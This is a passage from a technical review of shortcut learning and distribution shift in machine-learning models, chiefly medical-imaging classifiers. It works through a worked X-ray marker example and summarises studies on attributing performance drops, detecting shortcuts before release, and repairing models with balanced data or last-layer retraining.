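(A − B in development) + (B's own loss) + (B − A in use) = 10 + 0 + 35

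Using model B would have avoided 35 points of the drop. The other 10 points came only from the shortcut, and no training method could have preserved them, because no rule based on the two cues can exceed 85% accuracy in the hospitals that later use the models. Model B's own accuracy does not drop here, but it would if, say, a new scanner also blurred the lung findings.

The division depends on the comparison model. If that model had scored 70% in both settings, only 20 of the 45 points A lost would count as recoverable. The comparison is fair only if someone could have built the better model at the time. To choose B, the developers would have had to know that the markers were irrelevant and accept a lower test score.

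Zech's artificial cohorts, described earlier, allow part of this comparison with real X-rays. The network trained on the cohort with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai had an AUC 0.258 lower in Indiana than on its own cohort. The network trained on the balanced cohort scored 0.091 higher than that network in Indiana, so balanced training data would have recovered about a third of the loss, though this estimate is imprecise. The rest can't be divided in the same way, because each network's internal score came from a different test set.

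### Dividing the loss by type of shift

Investigators often have only the model that failed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for that situation, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which divides one model's drop in performance between covariate shift and concept shift.

To measure how far the answers have changed, one has to compare them for the same inputs, and some inputs may occur in only one of the two settings. Cai and colleagues therefore construct an artificial mix of inputs, the shared distribution, that favours inputs common to both. If an input x occurs with frequency p(x) in development and q(x) in use, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

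p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let P stand for development, Q for use and S for the shared distribution. Let e(S, P) be the model's error rate when the inputs come from the shared distribution and the answers follow the pattern in development, and define the other combinations in the same way. The rise in error is then

e(Q, Q) − e(P, P) = [e(S, P) − e(P, P)] + [e(S, Q) − e(S, P)] + [e(Q, Q) − e(S, Q)]

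The middle bracket measures the effect of concept shift, because the inputs stay fixed while the answers change. The first and last brackets measure effects of covariate shift. A large value in the first means that inputs the model already found hard have become more common. A large value in the last means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in development.

For model A, let the inputs be the marker and the lung findings. Their four combinations fall into two groups, because A's error rate depends only on whether the marker and findings agree (both present or both absent).

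| | Cues agree | Cues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of development images | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Share of images in use | 50% | 50% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 69.65% | 30.35% |
| A's error, answers as in development | 0.92% | 22.97% |
| A's error, answers as in use | 15% | 85% |

The weighting formula gives images whose cues agree a weight of 0.815 × 0.5 / 1.315, or about 0.310, and the others a weight of 0.185 × 0.5 / 0.685, or about 0.135. Scaling these weights to add up to 100% gives the shared shares in the third row. Each error rate below is an average weighted by the relevant shares. For example, 0.6965 × 15% + 0.3035 × 85% is 36.2%.

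| Inputs | Answers | A's error | Rise in points | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | 5.0% | | |
| Shared | Development | 7.6% | 2.6 | Covariate |
| Shared | In use | 36.2% | 28.6 | Concept |
| In use | In use | 50.0% | 13.8 | Covariate |

DISDE thus assigns 28.6 of the 45 points to concept shift and 16.4 to covariate shift. The split depends partly on how one defines the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mention the alternative of weighting each input by the smaller of its two frequencies, which here would give 27.0 and 18.0. They found that such choices made little difference to the conclusions of their own experiments.

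The choice of inputs matters much more. If the marker is the only input, all 45 points count as concept shift, because markers are equally common in both settings and only their link with illness has changed.

The opposite happens if the findings always match the diagnosis. The content of an image then determines the answer in both development and use, so there is no concept shift. Model A still follows the marker and still falls from 95% to 50%, but DISDE now assigns the whole loss to covariate shift (7.2 points in the first bracket and 37.8 in the last). The same holds whenever a stable feature in the input determines the answer, as in the tasks that Puli and colleagues used to argue against blaming dataset shift. The failure counts as covariate shift only because images whose cues disagree have become more common, and a model that used the findings would have classified those images correctly.

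DISDE can also give large terms when performance does not drop. For model B in the original example, it attributes 9.0 points to covariate shift and −9.0 points to concept shift. Images with conflicting cues become more common, which would lower B's performance if the answers were still related to the images as they were in development, but the findings now predict the answers for those images better than before. The size of a term therefore does not measure how much a model relies on a shortcut.

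Cai and colleagues intend DISDE to guide repairs to a model. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to concept shift and about 2 to covariate shift. A new model that also used education reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

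In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the model lost about 17 points on the general population. Nearly all of the loss was in the last term of the DISDE decomposition, which suggested that the training data lacked older people. Under DISDE this counts as a shift, but those who blame the training data would call it a badly chosen sample.

The method compares only two settings at a time, and it fails if they have no inputs in common. To find the shared distribution, an investigator trains a classifier to tell the two settings apart, then gives more weight to the cases that the classifier can't easily assign to either one. Zech's network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays, so raw images from different hospitals may include hardly any shared cases. Cai and colleagues get around this by comparing the features a network extracts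 instead of the images, but the result then depends on that network's training.

### Dividing it by causal mechanism

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, allow more than two categories. An investigator first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the probabilities of its values given the variables that directly affect it. The method estimates the model's performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms, then divides the total drop in performance among the mechanisms using Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to a joint payoff over every order in which the players could join. The mechanisms are the players here, so a mechanism that has not changed is assigned none of the drop.

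In the marker example, illness affects both the marker and the lung findings, so there are three mechanisms: how common illness is, how markers depend on illness, and how findings depend on illness. Only the marker mechanism differs between the hospitals, so it accounts for all 45 points of the drop. This answer is more useful than DISDE's because it gives the hospitals something they could investigate.

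But how the drop is divided depends on the graph. Suppose an investigator assumes instead that the diagnosis depends on the image, as it would if doctors made it by reading the X-ray. The two mechanisms are then the mix of images and the chance of illness for a given image. Changing the mix adds 6.95 points to A's error if it is changed first and 22.05 if it is changed second, for an average of 14.5. Changing the chances of illness adds 22.95 points if they are changed first and 38.05 if they are changed second, for an average of 30.5. The model and data are the same as before, but no mechanism in this graph corresponds to marking practice.

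Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model that predicts y from x. The model's error can grow by the same amount whether x causes y and the average of x rises, or y causes x and the average of y rises. The right attribution differs between the two cases, and in general no one can tell from the data alone which case it is. The method therefore requires someone to know the causal graph and to have observed every variable in it. For model A, that person would have to suspect the marker already in order to list it as a variable.

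When the graph is roughly right, the results can be useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the Midwestern United States and tested it in the South. They had deliberately made older patients scarce in the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age, and adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the performance gap by 36.6%.

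### Why neither method can blame the training

DISDE and the Shapley method both measure how a trained model's error changes as the data changes. Neither varies the training procedure, so both attribute the entire drop in performance to shifts in the data, including any part that another training procedure would have avoided.

Seeing the effect of training requires running the Shapley method on more than one model. Zhang and colleagues compared two networks trained on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better than their shape did. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with a technique designed to protect the worst-performing group of examples. When they changed the link between colour and label, the ordinary network lost accuracy and the Shapley method assigned the loss to that link. For the other network, it attributed almost no loss to the same change. The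 difference between the two networks comes from training, but neither attribution includes training as a cause.

The training method can also change which category a loss falls into. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classified land use in satellite images, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with a method meant to make its features look alike in old and new images. Both lost about 7 points on later images. Nearly all of the first network's loss counted as a shift in the features, while 5.3 points of the second's counted as a change in the link between features and answers.

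One could extend the Shapley method by making the choice of model a player. In the marker example, the starting point is model B in the development hospitals, at 85%, and the end point is model A in the later ones, at 50%. Switching only the model raises performance by 10 points and changing only the hospitals leaves it unchanged, but doing both lowers it by 35. The interaction between the two changes therefore lowers performance by 45 points. Shapley values assign half of that, 22.5 points, to each change. After subtracting the 10-point gain from switching models, the model accounts for 12.5 points of the 35-point drop and the shift for 22.5. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and no further data on the two models could confirm or refute it.

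*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that replaces its model with one trained on newer data and wants to know whether the new model will do worse on its original patients. The paper derives an upper limit on the change in error, with separate terms for the difference between the models and for covariate shift. The limit does not show how much each actually contributed to the change, and the derivation assumes no concept shift.

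### Whether all models lose accuracy together

If all models lost about the same amount of accuracy after a given shift, it would be hard to blame one model's training. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data from a different source or period. Once they rescaled the axes, the points lay close to a rising straight line for many pairs of datasets. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks, and changing the training time or the amount of training data only moved a model along it.

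The closest fits came from re-tests, in which researchers build a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they can. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original score predicted the re-test score with an R² of 0.996. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues created that re-test in 2019 and reported that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

Models A and B would form a falling line, since A is better in development and worse in use. The rising lines are therefore evidence that higher test scores seldom came from shortcuts that failed on the new data. They don't show that the drop was unavoidable, because all the models may share a weakness. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on both sets of photographs. The people did equally well on both, while every model did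 worse on the new set. The new photographs were evidently not harder for everyone, so a different way of recognising objects could avoid the drop.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it considerably.

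Zhang and colleagues applied their Shapley method to the same collection and assigned most of the losses to covariate shift. The two studies used different models and different splits of the hospitals, but together they show that this label can mislead, because a loss can count entirely as covariate shift even when another model with the same test score would have avoided it.

### Challenges to the straight line

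Researchers since 2024 have questioned how much people can learn about shortcuts from the rising lines. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined spurious correlations with wrong labels to produce falling lines, where networks with higher accuracy on the original kind of data do worse on the new data. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The line fell among networks that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones. It rose when the labels were clean and, less clearly, when they were noisy but the networks had not memorised them all.

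Their explanation is that a network needs irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels, so it gives wrong answers when those features later change. In these experiments, a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the line. The reversal required a fault in the data, a training procedure that fitted the fault, and a shift. Rafferty and Rajan found that medical images often have unreliable labels too, but the satellite experiment used an extreme amount of label noise.

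Another objection is that the rising line reflects which shifts researchers happened to test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the standard datasets contain no shift that would make a spurious cue harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such a cue, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold.

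Even when the new data does contain harmful cases, an average can hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in X-rays from four datasets and tested them on a fifth. Across all the images in the fifth dataset, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation. They found one, containing about three quarters of the images, where the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse on it.

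Because the researchers searched for a subset of images with a negative correlation, the main worry is that they could have found one in any data. Several checks make that unlikely. The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The result held, though less strongly, when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. The subset also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how many had support devices. By contrast, in PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of less than a tenth of the images.

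A correlation shows the direction of a trend and how closely models follow it, but not how many points of accuracy models gain or lose. The study also did not identify which cues the X-ray models used. Models trained on both images and text, but not specifically for the task, kept a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models robust, since both sets of X-rays may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data. In their published abstract, they say only that the rising line "can be an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples.

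The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that models' performance drops together under distribution shift, or that better training would have prevented the drop. To determine how much the model and the shift each contributed to a particular failure, someone has to test differently trained models on the kind of cases that went wrong.

### A loss within one institution

Researchers at the University of Chicago made such a comparison after a COVID-19 detector lost accuracy on different patients from the same institution. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out X-rays from the 9,860 patients in its development data, but 0.67 on X-rays from 5,893 other patients. The two collections covered overlapping periods and went through the same image processing. The team had earlier examined age, sex, vaccination, severity of illness, imaging equipment and dates, and none of them explained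 the difference.

Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the training in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*. If the newer collection only had different patterns, a model trained on it should regain the lost performance.

| Model | AUC, original collection | AUC, newer collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Final stage retrained on the newer collection | – | 0.61 |
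| Original, with further training on the newer collection | – | 0.70 |
| Original, with a penalty on large weights | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Average of 200 models with resampled training data | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Retraining made the result worse, possibly because the newer collection had only 3,771 training patients, compared with 6,310 originally. Further training of the original model helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the marker example, retraining at the later hospitals would produce model B and recover 35 points. The Chicago results show no similar gain, though a larger training set might have produced one.

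Shenouda and colleagues kept the original test patients and trained 200 models on training and validation data redrawn from the remaining patients. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.73 on the test patients, all below the original model's 0.76. The team suspects that the original model had benefited from a lucky division of the data.

Luck may be only part of the reason. The researchers drew patients with replacement, so each training set would have contained only about 63% of the available patients, some of them more than once. That could have lowered the scores, but it would probably have caused a similar fall on the newer collection, where the average dropped by only 0.01.

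Using the averages instead of the original scores shrinks the gap from 0.09 to about 0.05. An unusually high first score, rather than a fault in the model or a shift, may therefore account for close to half of the apparent loss. The other 0.05 could come from a shortcut, from harder cases in the newer collection, or from an unrecorded difference between the patients. The team varied the training but did not alter suspected cues in the images, so the experiments can't separate these possibilities.

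## Whether a shortcut can be found before release

Developers can find a shortcut more easily than investigators who start from a failure, because they have the training data and can alter a suspected cue before anyone uses the model. The case for blaming development is stronger if a check available at the time would have exposed the shortcut, whatever changed afterwards. Blaming developers when no such check existed would mean expecting them to have foreseen what happened after release.

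### Changing the cue and leaving the rest alone

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, study detectors of fake speech, which do very well on standard benchmarks but often badly on new recordings. A detector should learn the traces that synthesis leaves in a recording, such as irregularities in the sound wave's phase. But fake recordings also carry incidental marks of how they were made, such as an unusual amount of silence around the speech.

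Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut if a cue is associated with the label in the training data and the model's internal representation encodes that cue over and above the synthesis traces. They call fragility "the observable symptom, not the definition" of the fault, which fits the idea of a dormant fault. Neither condition requires the detector to fail, so developers can look for the fault while the model still performs well.

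To test the first condition, they measured eleven properties of the recordings and found that those describing silence strongly separated real from fake speech in the training data. To test the second, they added four seconds of silence or white noise before or after the fake speech. This changes the cue but leaves the synthesis traces intact, so a detector that relies on the traces should perform as before.

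The table compares two detectors with the same design and the same original training recordings. The developers trained one with added noise only, and the other with added noise, randomly trimmed silences, and simulated echoes and phone lines. The detection cost combines missed fakes and false alarms, and lower is better. The costs after the change were calculated from the reported relative increases.

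| Detection cost | Noise only | Silences trimmed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Silence added before fake speech | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Silence added after fake speech | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The first detector's cost rose more than 60-fold with silence at the start. Rubio and colleagues conclude that this detector relied on silence and that the second did not. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because the second detector's cost also rose, by nearly half. The first detector's increase is so large partly because its original cost was close to zero.

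Silence added at the start may also have removed speech as well as changing the cue. The detectors were trained on clips cut or extended to about four seconds. If the researchers cut the test clips the same way after adding the silence, hardly any speech would have remained. Silence added at the end could not have pushed speech out, so the rise from 0.004 to 0.18 is the safer evidence of a shortcut.

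Other changes are harder to interpret because they may remove legitimate features. When the researchers removed all sound below 2 kHz from both real and fake recordings, every detector did much worse. They attribute this to the loss of genuine synthesis traces, but the loss of a shortcut in the same frequencies could equally explain it. The silence test is clearer only if silence contains almost no genuine traces, and judging that requires knowledge of speech synthesis.

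Phone compression, by contrast, raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions (81% and 68%), so Rubio and colleagues class it as an ordinary shift and not a shortcut. This inference is weaker because detectors that shared a shortcut could also get worse together.

In the marker example, once the developers suspected the marker, they could easily test whether a model relied on it by adding a marker to each X-ray that lacked one and erasing it from each that had one. Model A would change its answer on every image and model B on none.

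### External tests

An external test can reveal a problem even if no one has identified the cue, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that the same shortcut may also work in the outside data. In the marker example, model A does worse than model B at an outside hospital only if the marker agrees with the diagnosis there less than 85% of the time. If it agrees 90% of the time, A would score 90% and B 85%, so A would pass the external test and the developers would release it.

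Testing at more hospitals helps only if their practices differ. A model's reliance on chest drains is hard to detect this way because doctors in many hospitals use them. A poor external result doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, since different labels or harder cases can also lower a score.

### Estimating the loss without outside data

Developers without outside data can still check their own data for shortcuts that a model could learn. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* did this by trying to predict heart attacks from the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. If such details predict the diagnosis, a shortcut is available, although a given model may not have learned it.

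Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a more general method. They shuffled the contents of each record, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the words and letters of a discharge summary, until no expert could read it. They then trained a new model of the same type on the shuffled records. Shuffling an image preserves how often each brightness value occurs, which can vary with the scanner and its settings, but destroys the anatomy. The researchers treat any success on shuffled data as a sign of shortcuts and subtract it:

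estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

For the Boston X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.72. The model's actual AUC was 0.73 on the Stanford images and 0.76 on the NIH images.

The study used 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients and five types of medical data. On average, the ordinary AUC was 0.20 above the external one, while the estimate was 0.04 below it. The estimate's typical error was larger, about 0.05, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. The estimate was least accurate for heart recordings, where it was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70. For the model trained on the Stanford images, the ordinary score was closer to the truth than the estimate.

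The method misses cues that depend on arrangement. If ill patients had a marker on the left of the image and healthy patients had the same marker on the right, the shuffled images would not reveal the difference. Ong Ly and colleagues therefore warn that their estimate is not a lower bound on external performance. The method makes the opposite error when a disease changes the overall brightness, because it then subtracts a genuine sign of illness. The researchers also found that pooling two hospitals' data did not remove the problem, perhaps because the model could identify the hospital and apply a separate shortcut for each.

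The formula can also underestimate a model that does not use the shortcut, as the marker example shows. Suppose shuffling hides the lung findings but leaves the marker's bright pixels detectable, so that a model trained on shuffled images scores 0.95. (AUC equals accuracy here because the rules give yes-or-no answers and half the patients are ill.) The estimate for model A is 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.50, which is correct. For model B it is 0.85 − 0.95 + 0.5 = 0.40, although B actually scores 0.85. The error arises because the shuffled score measures what a new model could learn from the data, not what the finished model learned.

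### Attribution maps and automated audits

DeGrave's team found the cues their COVID-19 detectors relied on by using attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. The researchers could see these cues and recognise them as irrelevant.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on planted cues and tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attribution maps, could reveal this. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on a cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reports more encouraging results for some explanation methods.

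Automated audits replace the inspection of single images with statistics over a whole dataset. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares three models:

- the model under audit
- a model trained for the same task on data balanced by a named attribute, such as sex
- a model trained to predict that attribute

OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each model. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's after removing what the balanced model's ranking can explain. A high value suggests that the audited model uses evidence of the attribute.

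The researchers tested OSCAR by planting a link between sex and fluid around the lungs in 10,000 training X-rays, with only 50 exceptions. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions, and fell towards zero as they added more exceptions.

To use OSCAR, a developer must already suspect a particular attribute, have it recorded for each image, and have enough exceptions to train a balanced model. The images must also line up with one another. A developer with such records could instead compare accuracy between groups. On balanced test data, one of the X-ray models was right only 26% of the time in its worst group, which is clear evidence of a problem even without OSCAR's maps. OSCAR also indicates where in the image the problem may lie.

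The same study found that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it much. A simple classifier recovered patients' sex from the features of a biased X-ray model with an AUC of 0.92 and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91. Yet the balanced model did far better in its worst group. Rubio's second condition is therefore too weak to establish reliance. The silence test is stronger evidence because it also measures how the detector's errors change.

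An average over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore made the three-model comparison for each image and grouped the results into eight recurring patterns. They used the errors in half the test images to predict which images in the other half were risky. The fifth they predicted to be riskiest contained 31% to 74% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

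Reviewers can use the highlighted regions to decide where to look first, but can't conclude that those regions caused the errors. Covering the suspected shortcut regions gave mixed results. With one type of network, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 6 to 12 points on chest X-rays but widened it by 4 to 10 points on images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. The researchers call these tests inconclusive because a partly covered image is unfamiliar to the model. They had also planted the correlations, so they knew which attribute to audit.

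### Searching for cues nobody has named

Text is easier to edit than images, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for possible shortcuts and the test of whether a classifier relies on them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a rule a computer can check, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

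They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns associated with the labels, and RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold, so an audit of the data alone would have ranked it near the top, yet neither model relied on it.

The rewriting was fairly reliable, with 94 of 100 checked examples keeping their correct answer. But an edit can change more than the intended pattern. The system can also detect a pattern only if someone could write it as a rule, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style.

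*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar approach to sound. The method extracts the moments that most influenced a classifier, has several AI models describe them, and combines the descriptions. It clearly exposed three of four learned shortcuts, including the use of laughter to recognise applause. The fourth, wind in recordings of birds, was described only as "continuous sound". The method also produced the description "explosion" for a model trained on applause without laughter, so a person still has to listen to the clips and decide which descriptions matter.

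### What a careful developer could have found

Any cue can look obvious after a failure, so a fairer standard is whether developers could have suspected it from facts they had or could easily have obtained. Several of the best-known shortcuts, suspected or confirmed, meet that standard.

| Possible shortcut | Check before release | Fact that would prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Image source in COVID-19 detectors | Predict the diagnosis from sharpness or contrast | Ill and healthy patients came from different collections |
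| Hospital in the pneumonia detector | Score a rule that uses only the hospital | Pneumonia rates differed between hospitals |
| Ink near moles | Compare the same mole with and without ink | Doctors mark suspicious moles |
| Antibiotic orders in the sepsis model | Recalculate the scores without the orders | Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect infection |
| Chest drains | Score patients without drains separately | Doctors need the diagnosis before treatment |

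The standard of care also changes over time. Researchers have documented such flaws in fake-speech benchmarks, beginning with the 2017 edition of the main contest, and the organisers of a recent edition trimmed silences from its test recordings. A developer who ignores silence today has less excuse than one who ignored it before those findings.

Some shortcuts would escape all these checks. Suppose the scanners on one ward slightly alter an image's texture without changing its overall brightness. Suppose also that nobody has recorded which scanner took which image, and that the outside hospitals have the same arrangement. The developers would have no attribute to audit and would not know which cue to edit, and the model's performance would not drop in an external test. An attribution map might highlight the lungs, just as it would for a sound model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*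 (2026) still describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

A cue can also be valid at release and lose its value later. Developers can test before release whether a model depends on a cue, but not how long the cue will remain informative. In 2008, for example, the developers of Google Flu Trends could have tested how much the model depended on each search term, but not the effect of search features that Google had yet to introduce. Even so, if model A's developers had tested it by adding and erasing markers, they could have told hospitals to check their marking practice before adopting the model and to retest it whenever that practice changed.

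## Whether better data and larger models remove shortcuts

If the training data caused a shortcut, better data should be enough to remove it, and in the marker example it can be. Suppose the developers add images from the hospitals that will later use the model, where markers are unrelated to illness. Once those images make up more than about 22% of the training set, the marker agrees with the diagnosis less than 85% of the time overall, and the best rule follows the lung findings instead.

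This assumes that the model can't identify an image's hospital. If it can, the most accurate rule uses the marker for images from the development hospitals and the findings for all others, so the shortcut remains. Zech's network identified hospitals almost perfectly, so the assumption may often be wrong.

### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding data from a second hospital improves a model. They used four chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second, and tested the two networks on held-out images from both datasets. This gave 108 comparisons, each repeated with three random seeds.

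The researchers divided the test images into four groups, patients with and without the label at each hospital, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training set more like the test set. When the researchers kept the size of the training set constant, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

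Their explanation, which Zech's artificial cohorts suggested, is that combining data from two hospitals with different disease rates creates a correlation between hospital and disease. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of NIH images.

A variation on the marker example shows how this can hurt patients. Suppose no image has a marker, the lung findings are right 85% of the time, and half the patients at the first hospital are ill. The best rule is then to follow the findings. The developers add a second hospital where only 5% of patients are ill. There, 4.25% of patients are ill with findings and 14.25% are healthy with findings, so most patients with findings are healthy. A model that recognises the second hospital gets its highest accuracy there, 95%, by classifying everyone as healthy, but its accuracy on that hospital's ill patients falls from 85% to zero.

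A model that uses the hospital as a cue should improve on the patients for whom the cue gives the right answer and get worse on the others. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which data from the second hospital did harm. As in Zech's study, a small part of an X-ray was enough to identify its source. A network could distinguish MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 by 8 pixels.

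Adding a hospital with few cases may also have contributed by making the disease rarer in the training set as a whole, which can make a network less likely to classify patients from any hospital as ill. Consistent with this, performance for most diseases worsened more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate, whereas a network could learn a hospital shortcut whether the added hospital's rate was higher or lower. However, the pattern in the 37 comparisons favours the shortcut explanation, because a general drop in positive diagnoses would affect ill patients at both hospitals.

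### Why balancing helps only sometimes

The obvious fix is to make disease equally common at both hospitals. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower disease rate. In the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing beat the unbalanced combination 45 times. But it beat training on the first hospital alone only 33 times, so in the other 14 the developers would have done better without the second hospital's data.

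In 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made the result worse, probably because it threw away data. Balanced data from two hospitals did worse than data from one in 27% of all comparisons, and in 16% when the researchers held the size of the training set constant.

Balancing can also leave part of the problem unsolved. Suppose a hazy area on an X-ray may come from either a disease or an old scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, learning which scanner took a hazy image changes the chance that the patient has the disease. Hospital and disease are then still related among images that look alike, even though they are unrelated across the whole dataset. Compton and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that balancing can fail this way when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital.

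Their experiment can't show exactly why balancing worked when it did, because discarding healthy patients both removes the link between hospital and disease and makes the disease more common in training. They did not test reweighting, which counts some images more heavily instead of discarding others.

### Choosing which data to add

Hospitals differ in more than their disease rates. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied predictions of death in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01.

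They wanted to predict how adding another hospital's data would change performance before training on the combined data. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not help. How easily a simple classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart was a better predictor, although its correlation with the change in performance was only −0.30. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

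This advice may conflict with the aim of removing shortcuts. In the marker example, the most similar hospital would also have a separate X-ray machine for its sickest ward, so its images would strengthen the shortcut. Similar data suits a model meant for one hospital, but a model meant for many needs data that includes cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. Even at the home hospital, average performance can improve while performance for some patients gets worse. The data from similar hospitals that raised the AUC to 0.855 also lowered accuracy in the worst demographic group from 75% to 50%, though Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain this.

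### Repairing a model that already has a shortcut

Developers who know the cue can label each training example by it and then change how much each resulting group counts. One method discards examples until all the groups are the same size. Another, Group DRO, keeps all the data but gives more weight during training to the groups on which the model does worst.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a repair that requires less computation. They trained a network in the ordinary way and discarded its last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers extract into an answer. They then trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

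| Accuracy in the worst group | Bird type | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Equal groups by discarding data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new last layer lowered average accuracy by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. Some loss is expected because the model no longer uses a cue that usually works.

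This result matters to the view that the learning method is at fault mainly because it shows that the network's earlier layers had learned to recognise the birds. The network's mistake was to give too much weight to the background, which matched the bird type in 95% of the photographs. The ordinary network got 73.8% in its worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced every background with plain grey. Even a network that had seen no exceptions to the match in training reached 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the original photographs.

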